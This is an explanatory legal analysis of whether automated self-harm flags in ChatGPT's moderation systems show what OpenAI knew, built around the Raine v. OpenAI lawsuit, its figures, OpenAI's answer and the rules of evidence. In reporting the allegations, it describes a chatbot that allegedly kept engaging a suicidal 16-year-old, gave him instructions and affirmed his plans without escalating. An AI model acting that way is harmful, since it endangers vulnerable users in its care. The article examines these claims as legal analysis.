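# Automated self-harm flags in chatbot moderation systems as evidence of what the developer knew

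## What is a self-harm flag, and what does it mean for a company to know something?

Companies that run AI chatbots use automated systems to check conversations for harmful content, including signs that a user may be thinking about suicide or self-harm. When such a system marks a message, it creates a record called a flag. These flags have become part of the argument in lawsuits against OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, by families of people who died by suicide. In *Raine v. OpenAI* (2025), the parents of a 16-year-old allege that OpenAI's systems flagged hundreds of their son's messages in the months before his death, and that the company therefore detected his crisis while it was happening.

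Suppose a user types to a chatbot, "I don't think I want to be here any more." A separate program scores the message for self-harm, and a database stores the score. The chatbot replies sympathetically and includes a helpline, and the conversation continues for another hour. No employee ever reads it. Did the company know that this person might be suicidal? Its computers held the information, but nobody who works there was aware of it. The answer is unclear from the ordinary meaning of "know", perhaps because a person used to learn this kind of information before it entered a company's files.

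### Three places where risk can register

One place is the model that writes the replies. OpenAI wrote in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that since early 2023 it had trained its models to withhold self-harm instructions and to answer with supportive language. The helpline in the invented reply would come from this kind of training. It shows that the model processed the message as a sign of distress, but the only record of this may be the conversation itself.

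A second place is the moderation classifier, a separate model from the chatbot that scores text or images for categories of harmful content. OpenAI offers one to the public for free as its Moderation API. According to OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026), the company trained that model on a mix of de-identified real-world data, examples labeled by experts, and synthetic text. ChatGPT uses a related tool; OpenAI's *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals* mentions "an internal version". OpenAI also told European regulators, in its transparency report for 2024, that it ran a specially trained version on shared ChatGPT conversations. A score from the public tool today may therefore differ from the score that OpenAI's internal tool gave the same message at the time.

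A human reviewer is an employee or contractor who opens a conversation and reads it. In its August 2025 post, OpenAI described human review only for users who seemed to be planning to harm other people. It said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy.

"The system" can mean the chatbot, a classifier or the company's employees, so the three are easy to confuse. In one paragraph of their complaint in *Raine v. OpenAI*, the Raines allege that when their son uploaded photographs of his injuries, "the product recognized a medical emergency". In another, they allege that OpenAI's image recognition correctly identified the injuries. The first allegation concerns the chatbot he was talking to, while the second might concern the chatbot or a classifier. They don't allege in either paragraph that an employee saw the photographs.

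Some newer components do not fit neatly into any of the three. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short factual notes that a separate model writes about earlier conversations. ChatGPT draws on them later if a serious safety concern arises, and OpenAI keeps them for a limited time. Such a note is more like an entry in a patient's file than a score, but it can be used without anyone reading it.

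### From score to escalation

The invented message first receives its scores. A score is a number between 0 and 1 that a classifier gives a message for one category. OpenAI's *Moderation*, the guide for developers who use the public tool, describes it as the model's confidence that the input contains content of that kind. Three of the categories concern self-harm. The general one covers content that promotes, encourages or depicts it. The "intent" category covers a speaker who expresses that they are harming themselves or intend to, and the "instructions" category covers encouragement or advice on how to do it. Say that "I don't think I want to be here any more" scores 0.55, 0.71 and 0.01 respectively. (The figures are made up.)

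The 0.71 describes the text and does not mean that the user has a 71% chance of attempting suicide. Only the intent category is about the speaker, and a passage from a novel could score highly in the general category without revealing anything about the person who pasted it. *Beyond the Flag* (Krishnan, Ahn and Kim, 2026) makes the related point that vendors built these tools to find content that breaks a policy, one message at a time, which is a different task from a clinician's grading of how much danger a person is in.

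The system then flags the message in each category where its score is above a set threshold. A threshold of 0.5 would produce flags in two categories and a threshold of 0.8 would produce none, even though the message and its scores are the same. In the sample output in OpenAI's guide, the system flags a still from a war film for violence, where it scores about 0.86, but not for graphic violence, where it scores about 0.38. Whether a flag exists thus depends partly on a setting that the company chose. In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that some content had slipped past its blocks, usually because the classifier underestimated how severe it was, and said it was tuning the thresholds.

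A flag is the record that a message crossed a threshold or otherwise received a tag, whether or not anyone saw it. The chatbot's replies can be flagged too. OpenAI warns developers that a refusal or other safety-minded reply may trigger a flag if it discusses harmful content. Anyone counting the flags in a conversation therefore has to check whether the user or the chatbot wrote each flagged message.

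Escalation is any step that a flag sets off, such as a changed reply, human review, an alert to a contact, or a report to the police. A score leads to one of these steps only if someone has built the connection. OpenAI advises developers to treat scores as signals for their own policies, useful for logging or for filling a human review queue, rather than as automatic decisions to block. OpenAI says that when it detects problematic content on ChatGPT, it usually warns the user or blocks the response.

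OpenAI describes human review more firmly in some documents than in others. In *Transparency & content moderation* (2026), the company says only that its team "may review flagged content". A week earlier, in *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), it said that trained staff assess flagged conversations in context because automated systems can miss intent or nuance. The earlier post is mostly about violence toward others, which may explain the difference.

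Since May 2026, adults have been able to sign up for a much more definite procedure for self-harm, described in OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026). The user names a friend or relative, who must accept. If automated monitoring then detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact. A small team of trained people reviews the situation, aiming to finish in under an hour. If the reviewers agree that the concern is serious, the contact receives a brief alert without a transcript.

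If the invented user had enrolled and the monitoring had picked up the message, someone at OpenAI would have reviewed the situation that evening, and it would be far easier to establish what the company knew. Without some such connection to a human reviewer, the flag may only be stored in the database.

### Actual knowledge, constructive knowledge and willful blindness

Lawyers use "knowledge" for several different things, and a landlord with a broken stair is enough to tell them apart.

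Actual knowledge is real awareness of a fact. FindLaw's legal dictionary gives "direct and clear awareness" as its first meaning. A landlord who sees a split stair tread and steps over it has actual knowledge of the damage. An injured tenant can prove this without a confession, for instance with an email in which the landlord asks a carpenter for the price of a repair. In a 1975 passage quoted in Dog Bite Law's *Actual Knowledge*, a California appeal court accepted that circumstantial evidence can prove actual knowledge, provided the inference is not speculation.

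Constructive knowledge is knowledge that the law attributes to someone who should have known with reasonable care. Here the landlord never saw the split tread, but it had been there for six weeks on a staircase that any sensible owner would have checked. Under California's standard jury instruction for this situation, *CACI No. 1011. Constructive Notice Regarding Dangerous Conditions on Property* (Judicial Council of California, 2024), jurors decide whether the danger had existed long enough for an owner using reasonable care to discover it and deal with it. Failing to inspect is a weak defense under that test, and Boord (2020), writing for plaintiffs' lawyers in *Can absentee landlords escape liability by claiming they never inspected?*, calls it no defense at all.

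Willful blindness is deliberately avoiding confirmation of a fact one believes is probably true. Suppose a tenant calls to say that a stair feels loose. The landlord thinks the tenant is probably right, but tells the caretaker to stay away from that staircase so that nobody can confirm it. A landlord who gave the stair no thought would merely be careless.

The kind of knowledge an injured person must prove depends on the legal rule, which can differ even within one building. Under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1006. Landlord's Duty* (2003), a landlord must take precautions in areas the landlord controls against dangers the landlord knew of or reasonably should have known of. In areas the tenant controls, the duty applies only if the landlord actually knew of the danger and had the right and ability to fix it. So a landlord who should have known about a split stair tread,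 but didn't, could be liable if it was on the shared staircase but not if it was inside a tenant's apartment.

A company has no mind, so courts decide what it knows through imputation, the legal rule that what an agent or employee knows counts as known by the company. If the caretaker sees the split tread in the course of the job, the firm that owns the building will generally count as knowing about it. This rule is harder to apply to a moderation classifier, which is more like a sensor under the stair that sends a reading to a server nobody checks. Whether the owner should have checked the server is a question about constructive knowledge. The owner actually knew only if the reading itself counts as awareness or if a person was aware of it.

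### Knowing about some users and knowing about this one

Suppose a surveyor's report estimates that one in seven hundred of a landlord's thousands of staircases will fail this year. The landlord then knows of a danger, and a responsible owner would use better timber or inspect more often. But the landlord still doesn't know that the staircase at a particular address is about to give way.

In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, published in October 2025, OpenAI estimated that around 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. Krishnan and colleagues put this at more than 1.2 million people a week. OpenAI could hardly deny after this that it knew many of its users may be at risk. But Adam Raine had died that April, so the estimate cannot by itself establish what the company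 knew while he was using ChatGPT. The safety training that OpenAI dates to early 2023 is better evidence, because a company does not train a chatbot to respond to suicidal users unless it expects some of its users to be suicidal.

The Raines allege both kinds of knowledge in *Raine v. OpenAI*. They claim that executives knew certain features of the chatbot would endanger minors and other vulnerable users, and that OpenAI's systems tracked their son's decline in real time. Test results, internal research and executives' emails could support the claim about the product. The claim about their son needs records tied to his account, such as flags. The two kinds of knowledge also call for different responses. A company that knows its product endangers some users can redesign it, test it further or warn everybody. To end one conversation or alert one person's family, it has to know which conversation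 and which person.

The distinction is less clear than the staircase comparison suggests. OpenAI's estimate appears to rest on automated detection in individual conversations, because OpenAI discusses in a footnote how often the conversations "flagged by our system" really are unsafe. A company can count such conversations without any employee learning who was in them, but the count may depend on records that could, in principle, be traced to particular people.

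An employee who reads a flag learns that a classifier gave certain words a high score, but that isn't enough to know that the user is in danger. In the same footnote, OpenAI compares the problem to testing for a rare disease, where even an accurate test can give positive results for more healthy people than sick ones. How strongly a flag, or a long run of them, supports the conclusion that the user is in danger depends partly on the classifier's error rates and partly on what else the employee could see.

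### What a complaint is

Most of the public detail about flags in the Raine case comes from the complaint, the document that opens a civil lawsuit and contains the plaintiffs' allegations and legal claims. Matthew and Maria Raine filed it in San Francisco Superior Court on August 26, 2025. Their claims include defective design, failure to warn, negligence and wrongful death.

A complaint is one side's account. The Raines state in the opening pages of theirs that they speak from personal knowledge about themselves and "upon information and belief as to all other matters". This routine phrase means that they believe something to be true without having witnessed it, and it covers their claims about what OpenAI's systems recorded.

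An allegation becomes an established fact in the case if the defendant admits it or if a judge or jury finds it proved. Before then, the defendant may ask the judge to dismiss the case. The judge generally assumes that the alleged facts are true and decides whether the law would then provide a remedy. A plaintiff who survives this challenge has shown that the claim is legally possible but has not yet proved any facts. The families' suits against OpenAI were still in dispute in San Francisco on December 1, when KQED published *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* (2026), and the Raines' account of the flags remains an allegation.

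## What does the Raine complaint say OpenAI's systems recorded?

Adam Raine was a high school student in California who began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024. His parents allege that by December he was telling the chatbot he found it calming to know he could end his life, and that he eventually exchanged more than 650 messages a day with it. He died on April 11, 2025, at 16. After searching his devices, his parents sued OpenAI, its chief executive Sam Altman, and a number of unnamed employees and investors on August 26.

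Most of the allegations about monitoring in *Raine v. OpenAI* are in paragraphs 69 to 78 of the complaint. Paragraphs 69 to 73 concern the information OpenAI's systems held about Adam, and paragraphs 74 to 78 concern what OpenAI could have done about it.

### The flags and their scores

In paragraph 70, the Raines allege that "the system" flagged 377 messages for self-harm content, with 181 scoring above 50% and 23 above 90% (0.5 and 0.9 on the scale from 0 to 1). By those figures, about 48% of the flagged messages scored above 0.5 and about 6% scored above 0.9. The other 196 scored 0.5 or lower.

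The total of 377 flags depends partly on the flagging threshold, which the complaint doesn't give. If a single threshold produced all 377, it must have been below 0.5. The figures of 181 and 23 are easier to interpret because the complaint gives a cutoff for each.

It is also slightly unclear who wrote these messages. The Raines don't say in paragraph 70, but in paragraph 120 they refer to "377 of Adam's messages". By their count, Adam mentioned suicide 213 times, so if he wrote all the flagged messages, at least 164 of them did not mention it explicitly. That is plausible, since self-harm is a wider category than suicide and people often talk about both indirectly.

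ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times by the same count, about six times as often as Adam Raine did. The Raines use this comparison to criticize the chatbot's replies, but it adds little evidence about monitoring. The count also doesn't distinguish replies that encourage suicide from replies that give a suicide hotline number. The Raines acknowledge elsewhere that ChatGPT sometimes added crisis resources, which they call perfunctory.

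The trend may matter more than the totals. The Raines allege that flagged messages rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to over 20 a week by April 2025. Over the about 19 weeks from December 1 to April 11, 377 flags would average nearly 20 a week. Since the count started at two or three, some weeks must have been well above 20. Weekly counts would show when the rise became obvious, and therefore how long OpenAI had to respond, but the Raines give only the starting and ending rates.

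### What the systems recorded and what analysis "would have revealed"

The Raines also allege that OpenAI's moderation technology scored every message and uploaded image for self-harm, violence and sexual content. ChatGPT's memory feature, which saves details about a user for later conversations, had allegedly stored that Adam was 16 and that he had called the chatbot his "primary lifeline". Usage data allegedly showed that by March 2025 he spent an average of 3.7 hours a day on ChatGPT, often past 2 a.m., and that 67% of his conversations included mental health themes.

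Someone who saw all of this information together would learn much more than they could from the flags alone. But a company can store a user's age, hours of use and scores in separate systems without anyone combining them. The Raines do not allege in these paragraphs that an employee combined them or read any of the flagged messages. Their complaint names "John Doe" employees as defendants, but it accuses them of rushing the launch and neglecting suicide safeguards, not of ignoring an alert about Adam.

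In paragraph 72, the Raines allege that OpenAI's technology "could perform conversation-level analysis", meaning a search for patterns across whole chat sessions. They say that analyzing Adam's conversations this way "would have revealed" increasing isolation, practice attempts, farewells and a timeline. The wording suggests that OpenAI never ran this analysis on his account. If so, the paragraph supports an argument that OpenAI should have known about his condition, but it is poor evidence that OpenAI did know. The difference is easy to miss because the Raines placed the paragraph under a heading about systems that "Tracked Adam's Crisis in Real-Time".

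Paragraph 69 has a similar gap. The Raines introduce "the following analysis" of what the systems recorded without saying who carried it out, so it is unclear whether the scores were produced at the time of the conversations or later.

The photographs in which OpenAI's image recognition allegedly identified injuries date from March and early April. Adam's last photograph, sent a few hours before his mother found him, showed his preparations but scored 0% for self-harm risk "according to OpenAI's Moderation API". The Raines argue that this was a failure because OpenAI's systems had months of context by then.

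The zero score supports a claim that the product was badly designed, but it weakens a claim that OpenAI knew from the classifier what was happening that night. To show knowledge, the Raines can instead cite the chatbot's reply, "I know what you're asking, and I won't look away from it," which is much more explicit than any score. But a court would have to accept that text generated by a model can show what a company was aware of.

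### The comparison with copyrighted text

In paragraphs 74 to 78, the Raines allege that OpenAI never stopped a conversation with Adam although it had the means to do so. As evidence, they say that ChatGPT automatically refuses other requests. It tells users who ask for the full text of *Empire of AI*, Karen Hao's book about OpenAI, that the book is under copyright. When Adam asked for an image of a famous public figure, ChatGPT told him that the request broke its content policy. The Raines also cite a June 2025 hearing in a copyright case against OpenAI, where they say the company explained how it trains models to refuse dangerous requests.

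The Raines use the comparison to argue that a safer design was feasible, since OpenAI already used it for copyright. Under California law, a design can be defective if its risks outweigh its benefits, and a feasible safer design strengthens the plaintiff's case. The Raines also use the comparison to argue that the omission was deliberate. In paragraph 78, they allege that OpenAI "chose not to deploy" these tools for conversations about suicide.

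The examples don't quite support this. In each, ChatGPT refuses one request but doesn't end the conversation, and the image refusal ends with an offer of other help. Refusals like these could also come from the chatbot's training without a flag, so they don't establish that OpenAI had connected its classifier to an automatic stop. Suddenly ending a conversation could also do much more harm than withholding the text of a book, because a suicidal person might lose the one place where they were talking about their suicidal thoughts.

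The comparison shows that OpenAI could enforce a firm rule against a type of content when it chose to. OpenAI says it has also trained its models to follow such a rule against self-harm instructions since early 2023. The disagreement may therefore be more about why a safeguard did not work for Adam than about whether one existed.

### How the flags support each claim

The Raines bring seven claims, and the flags do different work in them.

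The first claim, strict liability for a design defect, does not require the Raines to prove that OpenAI was careless. They cite the 377 flags, the 23 high scores and a claimed accuracy of up to 99.8% (a figure that means little without knowing how OpenAI measured it), but allege that no safety device ended the conversations, notified Adam's parents or directed him to human help. The flags serve as evidence that the system could have triggered a safety response but had none connected to it. This claim does not depend on whether anyone at OpenAI knew about Adam, just as a smoke detector without a siren is badly designed whether or not its manufacturer knows about a particular fire.

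The second claim is strict liability for failure to warn, which covers dangers that were "known or knowable" when OpenAI distributed the product. The Raines allege that OpenAI knew of these dangers when it released GPT-4o, the model Adam used, partly through its moderation technology and "real-time user harm documentation". OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, about seven months before the December flags, so Adam's flags can't show what OpenAI knew at release. Flags from earlier users might show this, or Adam's might count if the duty to warn continued after release.

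In their negligent design claim, the Raines argue that the product gathered extensive information about Adam's suicidal thoughts and attempts yet still gave him instructions, and that this demonstrates "conscious disregard" of the risk. The phrase is also part of their case for punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant and not just compensate the family. Evidence that a person saw the flags would help them most here, because it is hard to prove conscious disregard of a risk that nobody noticed.

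In paragraph 155, part of the fourth claim (negligent failure to warn), the Raines allege that OpenAI had "actual knowledge" of "specific dangers" through its moderation systems, usage data, warnings from its safety team, and Altman's remark that teenagers used ChatGPT as "a therapist, a life coach". Despite the word "specific", these are dangers to a group of users. Altman's remark was not about Adam, and the warnings that the Raines say OpenAI should have given, such as age restrictions and guidance for parents, would have gone to everyone. In this claim, Adam's flags are only one example of the danger.

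The fifth claim is brought under California's unfair competition law and relies less on the flags. The Raines allege that OpenAI practiced psychology without a license, partly through its "monitoring processes", and promoted safety features that it knew routinely failed. They also cite the state law that makes it a crime to deliberately aid, advise or encourage a suicide. Lawyers in four related cases use the same law to support negligence claims, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026).

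The last two claims are for wrongful death, which compensates relatives for their own loss, and survival, which lets them pursue claims the person who died could have brought. Both require proof that OpenAI did something wrong, so the flags matter to them mainly as evidence for the earlier claims.

### What changed in October 2025

The Raines amended their complaint in October 2025. *Raine v. OpenAI, First Amended Complaint* renumbers the ten paragraphs about monitoring but repeats them almost word for word, with the same figures for the flags. It adds an account of how OpenAI changed the rules for ChatGPT's behavior.

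According to the Raines, OpenAI's guidelines from July 2022 told ChatGPT to refuse self-harm content with a reply such as "I can't answer that". On May 8, 2024, five days before launching GPT-4o, OpenAI replaced those guidelines with its Model Spec, a longer rulebook. The Spec told ChatGPT to give users space to feel heard, encourage them to seek support and offer crisis resources, but not to "change or quit the conversation". On February 12, 2025, OpenAI left self-harm out of the Spec's section on disallowed content and put it in a section about taking extra care in risky situations.

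*News Alert* (2025), a press notice for the amended complaint, describes the amendment as a move "from reckless indifference to intentional misconduct". The original complaint mainly accused OpenAI of cutting months of safety testing to a week and writing contradictory rules because it was rushed. The Raines now accuse it of deliberately removing a protection to keep users engaged. This new theory appears in the facts they allege, but their seven claims have not changed, and they still use the phrase "conscious disregard" when they ask for punitive damages.

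The original complaint presents the flags as warnings that OpenAI failed to act on. In the amended complaint, they could also show the effects of OpenAI's decision to change its rules. The Raines allege, on information and belief, that OpenAI's internal reports showed a sharp rise in mental health crises among users after May 2024. If OpenAI loosened its rules again while looking at such reports, that would be much stronger evidence of intent than the scores from one teenager's account.

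The theory has some problems. The 2022 guidelines, as reproduced in the amended complaint, define self-harm content as material that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" it. The Raines read this as a ban on any discussion of suicide, but a person who says they feel hopeless is not obviously asking for material that promotes it. The Raines also acknowledge that the February 2025 Spec still told ChatGPT not to encourage or enable self-harm. They respond that OpenAI knew this instruction was ineffective, and they cite its blog post of August 26, 2025, in which the company acknowledged that parts of the model's safety training may degrade in long conversations.

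The new figures are also difficult to reconcile with the old ones. The press notice reports a few dozen chats a day in January, 1.6% of them with self-harm language, and 300 a day in April, 17% with such language. If a "chat" is a message, about 51 messages a day contained self-harm language in April, or more than 350 a week. The complaint reports "over 20" flagged messages a week. Even if 300 was a peak and not an average, the gap is too large for both figures to measure the same thing. The higher figure may come from a keyword search or include the chatbot's replies. If it counts only Adam's own messages about self-harm, the classifier missed most of them.

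### OpenAI's answer

In its answer, filed in November 2025, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. It said the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, that he had significant risk factors for suicide before he used it, and that he had broken its terms of use. In a passage quoted in Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*, OpenAI said that to the extent the harm could be attributed to any cause, it resulted from his "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use of ChatGPT".

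The referrals are a serious reply to the accusation that OpenAI did nothing. They also fit the Raines' description of a chatbot that offered crisis resources and then carried on, so both sides could be right about the transcripts. But the Raines say in their amended complaint that ChatGPT often gave no warning at all, even in a first exchange. The referrals make it harder for OpenAI to argue that the signs of distress were too faint for its systems to detect, because if ChatGPT told Adam to seek help more than 100 times, it was responding to such signs more than 100 times.

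His earlier risk factors bear on causation. The Raines themselves quote an April message in which he told ChatGPT that he had been suicidal since he was about 11. OpenAI can argue from this that his illness had a long history and other causes. The Raines can answer that a vulnerable user needed more protection, and that he had told ChatGPT he was vulnerable. They have to prove that OpenAI's conduct was a substantial factor in his death, but not that it was the only one.

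OpenAI's argument about its terms of use is weaker on the question of what the company knew. The terms require users under 18 to have a parent's permission, but the Raines allege that ChatGPT's memory feature had recorded their son Adam's age. It is also hard for OpenAI to call his use of ChatGPT "unforeseeable" when it ran a classifier with categories for self-harm.

None of these arguments depends on whether there were 377 flags or on who saw them. OpenAI can deny that ChatGPT caused the death without discussing the scores. California usually allows a defendant to deny an unsworn complaint as a whole, without answering it number by number, so leaving out the scores would not concede that the Raines' figures are correct. To test the figures, the Raines need OpenAI's logs, which they would normally obtain through discovery, when each side must hand over relevant evidence.

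### The coordinated cases

Other families' lawsuits soon complicated discovery. On November 14, 2025, lawyers from the Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project asked for a single judge to manage eight cases against OpenAI, including the Raines'. Five were wrongful death cases, and two concerned minors. OpenAI supported the request. The Raines opposed it, as did First County Bank, which was suing over the killing of a woman by her son, a ChatGPT user.

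Judge Stephen Murphy of San Francisco Superior Court granted the petition for coordination in *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026), dated February 3. Coordination puts similar lawsuits from different counties before one judge for shared questions of law and evidence. The order covers 12 cases, although Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) had counted 13 the day before. The cases became Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding 5431 (JCCP 5431), which Tech Justice Law Project's *Case Update* confirms is in San Francisco.

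Murphy also paused the cases until a coordination judge could take over. During the pause, no one could file discovery motions or continue challenges to the complaints, though the lawyers still had to discuss existing disputes over evidence. The Raines therefore could not ask a judge to force OpenAI to produce its moderation records.

On April 13, 2026, federal judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss a related lawsuit brought for the estate of the son in the First County Bank case, who had also killed himself. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that he found the federal and state claims different enough to proceed at the same time. He did not decide whether OpenAI was liable.

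By December 1, 2026, the state proceeding had grown to 33 lawsuits before Judge Ethan Schulman, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). A central dispute was still whether ChatGPT is a product. OpenAI calls it a "software based service" in filings quoted in National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). In a separate case against the chatbot company Character.AI, a court had treated the chatbot as a product because the claims concerned particular design features.

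If OpenAI wins this argument, the Raines could lose both of their strict liability claims, including the one for which the flags matter even if nobody at OpenAI knew about them. Their case would then depend more on negligence, and on proving what OpenAI knew or should have known.

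## What must be shown before a flag can count as evidence?

OpenAI's systems may have recorded the 377 flags while Adam Raine was alive, or someone may have produced them by testing his conversations after he died. The Raines' *Complaint* (2025) is consistent with both. It alleges monitoring "in real-time", but it presents the figures as an "analysis" and says the zero score for his last photograph came from the Moderation API, which outsiders can run on a saved conversation at any time.

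### Where the Raine scores may have come from

The Raines filed their complaint before discovery, so they probably did not have OpenAI's internal logs. An analyst could have taken the conversations they found on their son's devices, sent each message to the public Moderation API, and counted the results. The API returns a yes-or-no flag and a set of scores for each message, which are the two kinds of figure the Raines report.

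Some other numbers in the same passage also look like an analyst's work. The Raines say that OpenAI's systems "tracked" 213 mentions of suicide, but anyone could get that number by searching the transcripts, and it would be odd for a moderation system to keep a running count of one word. Someone also had to decide what counts as a mental health theme before finding one in 67% of their son's conversations. It seems simpler to suppose that the family's side produced these figures and the lawyers then described them as things OpenAI had tracked, though OpenAI's systems might have produced them.

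The lawyers certainly had some kind of analysis by December 2025. *The Washington Post*, in a passage quoted by Currier (2025), reported that they "shared analysis of Adam's account" with its journalists. According to Free Press Journal's *Here's What A Teen Spoke To ChatGPT*, the account data showed 74 warnings against suicide, while OpenAI says the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Both counts could be right if the two sides counted different things.

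The records may also have been created at different times. ChatGPT would have saved the memory entries about Adam's age and his "primary lifeline" while he was using it, even if someone calculated the scores months later.

Neither side appears to have settled publicly who computed the scores or when. The Raines' *First Amended Complaint* repeats the passage without addressing either point. In a statement about the case, OpenAI (2025) objected that the original complaint used "selective portions" of the chats, and said it had given the court the transcripts under seal. This objection concerns the conversations, not the scores. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) likewise quotes the company relying on a "full reading of his chat history". Some press coverage has ignored the question; Fortune (2025), for example, reported as fact that OpenAI's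 systems had found the 377 messages.

The wording of the legal document suggests, but does not prove, that the calculation was done later, at least for the last photograph. OpenAI's logs would show when it was done.

### What each origin would prove

A score that OpenAI logged at the time is evidence of notice, meaning that a warning reached the company while it could still act. The score establishes that OpenAI had the information on a particular date, though not that a person read it. The next question is who should have looked at it.

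A later score shows only what OpenAI could have detected, not that it scored the conversation at the time. It could still help the Raines with their design claims and an argument about constructive knowledge, because it suggests that a safeguard was feasible and cheap.

Even that argument depends on how closely the test matches the system OpenAI was running, since the public tool and ChatGPT's internal version may score the same message differently.

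This also affects the photograph's score of zero. If an analyst produced that score later with the public tool, the internal classifier might still have given the photograph a high score that night, so the zero would not rule out that the photograph had triggered a warning to OpenAI.

### The chain from a score to a warning

The invented message from earlier, "I don't think I want to be here any more", scored 0.71 for intent. To use that score as evidence that the company had notice, a lawyer would need to prove several more things about it.

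The first thing to show is that the company's system produced the score at all. A database entry would prove this, unlike a transcript. The entry must also reliably record when the system scored the message. If the system scores messages in a batch overnight, the company had its warning the next morning, not during the conversation.

The lawyer then needs to know which version of the classifier and which threshold the company was using on the day the message was sent. Telling a jury that the company "flagged" the message would be misleading if the lawyer had chosen the threshold.

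Where the score went matters just as much. A company learns little about a user from a score that feeds a monthly statistic with the user's name removed. A score in a review queue is much closer to a warning. Access records might show which employees could open the queue and, as a separate fact, whether any of them opened this entry.

Finally, the lawyer has to show what happened after the flag. The Raines allege that OpenAI never stopped a conversation with Adam, but a flag could have had a less visible effect, such as changing the chatbot's next reply. If a flag caused a helpline message to appear, OpenAI did respond, and the dispute would be over whether its response was adequate. The flag may have had no effect if the message came from the chatbot's training instead.

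### Getting the record before a jury

A judge decides whether the jury may see a piece of evidence. The party offering it must first authenticate it by showing that it is what that party claims. California requires only enough evidence for a jury to find that the item is genuine. OpenAI could hardly argue that a log from its own database was fake, and one of its engineers could explain how the system writes entries. For scores that the plaintiffs computed, the analyst would have to testify about which messages went into which version of the tool, and when. The analyst would also need a complete transcript, but OpenAI has filed its own copy, so the two sides can compare theirs.

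The next likely objection is that a flag is hearsay, meaning a statement made outside the courtroom and offered to prove that it is true. Courts usually exclude hearsay because nobody can cross-examine the speaker. In *People v. Goldsmith* (2014), a case about a red-light camera ticket, the prosecution relied on photographs, a video and data printed on the images, including how long the light had been red. The California Supreme Court decided that this evidence was not hearsay, because under California's Evidence Code only a person can make a statement. It also accepted an investigator's testimony about how the cameras worked as enough to authenticate the images.

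The same reasoning should apply to a score, since no person writes it. Judge Jesse Furman, who chairs the committee that drafts the federal rules of evidence, reaches a similar result for a slightly different reason in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026). He says the hearsay rule probably does not apply to AI output because the rule's remedy is cross-examination, and nobody can cross-examine an AI process.

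Logs can also contain people's statements, such as a reviewer's note beside a flag saying "this looks serious." The Raines could still offer such a note to show what the reviewer was thinking, rather than to prove that the situation was serious. A lawyer could likewise offer Adam's own messages to show what OpenAI received.

*Goldsmith* applies imperfectly here because the camera recorded a car and timed a light, while a classifier predicts what a sentence means. The prediction's reliability matters a great deal if the Raines use a score of 0.9 to prove that Adam was in danger, but less if they use it to prove that OpenAI received a warning, because a warning can give notice even if it later turns out to be wrong. OpenAI could reply that its flags were wrong so often that nobody could reasonably have treated one as a warning. California judges can also exclude an expert's opinion that rests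 on unreliable methods, so an analyst who produced the scores later should expect questions about the method.

### The proposed federal rule on AI evidence

Federal courts apply a reliability test to expert witnesses under Rule 702, but a party might avoid the test by offering a machine's output without an expert. The federal committee proposed Rule 707 to prevent this. The rule would apply the same standard to machine output that would count as expert testimony if a person gave it.

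The committee published the proposal for comment in August 2025. In May 2026, it decided not to move forward for the time being, but it did rewrite the draft. As Furman describes it, the new version would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the AI system reliably produced the evidence, and would allow other proof only in exceptional circumstances. It defines AI broadly enough to include a moderation classifier. The accompanying note would have judges ask what records a system keeps, what it deletes and whether anyone can reproduce its output. These would be good questions to ask about the Raine scores.

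The rule might still not apply to a score that a party offers only to show that the company had notice. A statement that the system sent the company the score on March 4 is not an expert opinion, but a claim that the score shows the user was suicidal looks much more like one.

The American Association for Justice, which represents plaintiffs' lawyers, argued that the original draft of proposed FRE 707 was so broad that it could burden routine evidence such as location data, according to National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026) reports that speakers at expert panels on October 15, 2026, had trouble separating AI-generated conclusions from ordinary uses of software. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the wider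 AI rulemaking project. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that any version of the rule was more than three years from taking effect.

Rule 707 would not govern the Raines' case, because the coordinated lawsuits are in California state court and the state has its own Evidence Code. The rule could matter in later federal lawsuits about chatbots, or in California if the state copied it.

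### Obtaining the logs

In discovery, the Raines can request electronic files, send written questions, and take sworn testimony from whoever OpenAI designates as most qualified to explain the system. Besides the flags themselves, they need the thresholds, the version history, the access records and the schedule on which OpenAI deletes data. If OpenAI refuses, they can ask the judge to order it to comply.

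OpenAI might object that the details of its safety systems are trade secrets. Chatbot companies sometimes claim ownership of the conversations too. A written question to Matthew Raine, published by the Senate Judiciary Committee (2025), concerned terms of service that call users' chat logs "proprietary data". These labels do not by themselves exempt records from discovery. A judge who accepts that the records are sensitive can limit who sees them.

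Privacy can be a more serious objection. In their copyright lawsuit against OpenAI, The New York Times and other publishers wanted ChatGPT's logs to look for copies of their articles. In November 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. OpenAI (2025) objected that this would be among "the largest transfers of private personal information ever ordered" by a federal trial court, and that the users had no stake in the case. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in January 2026.

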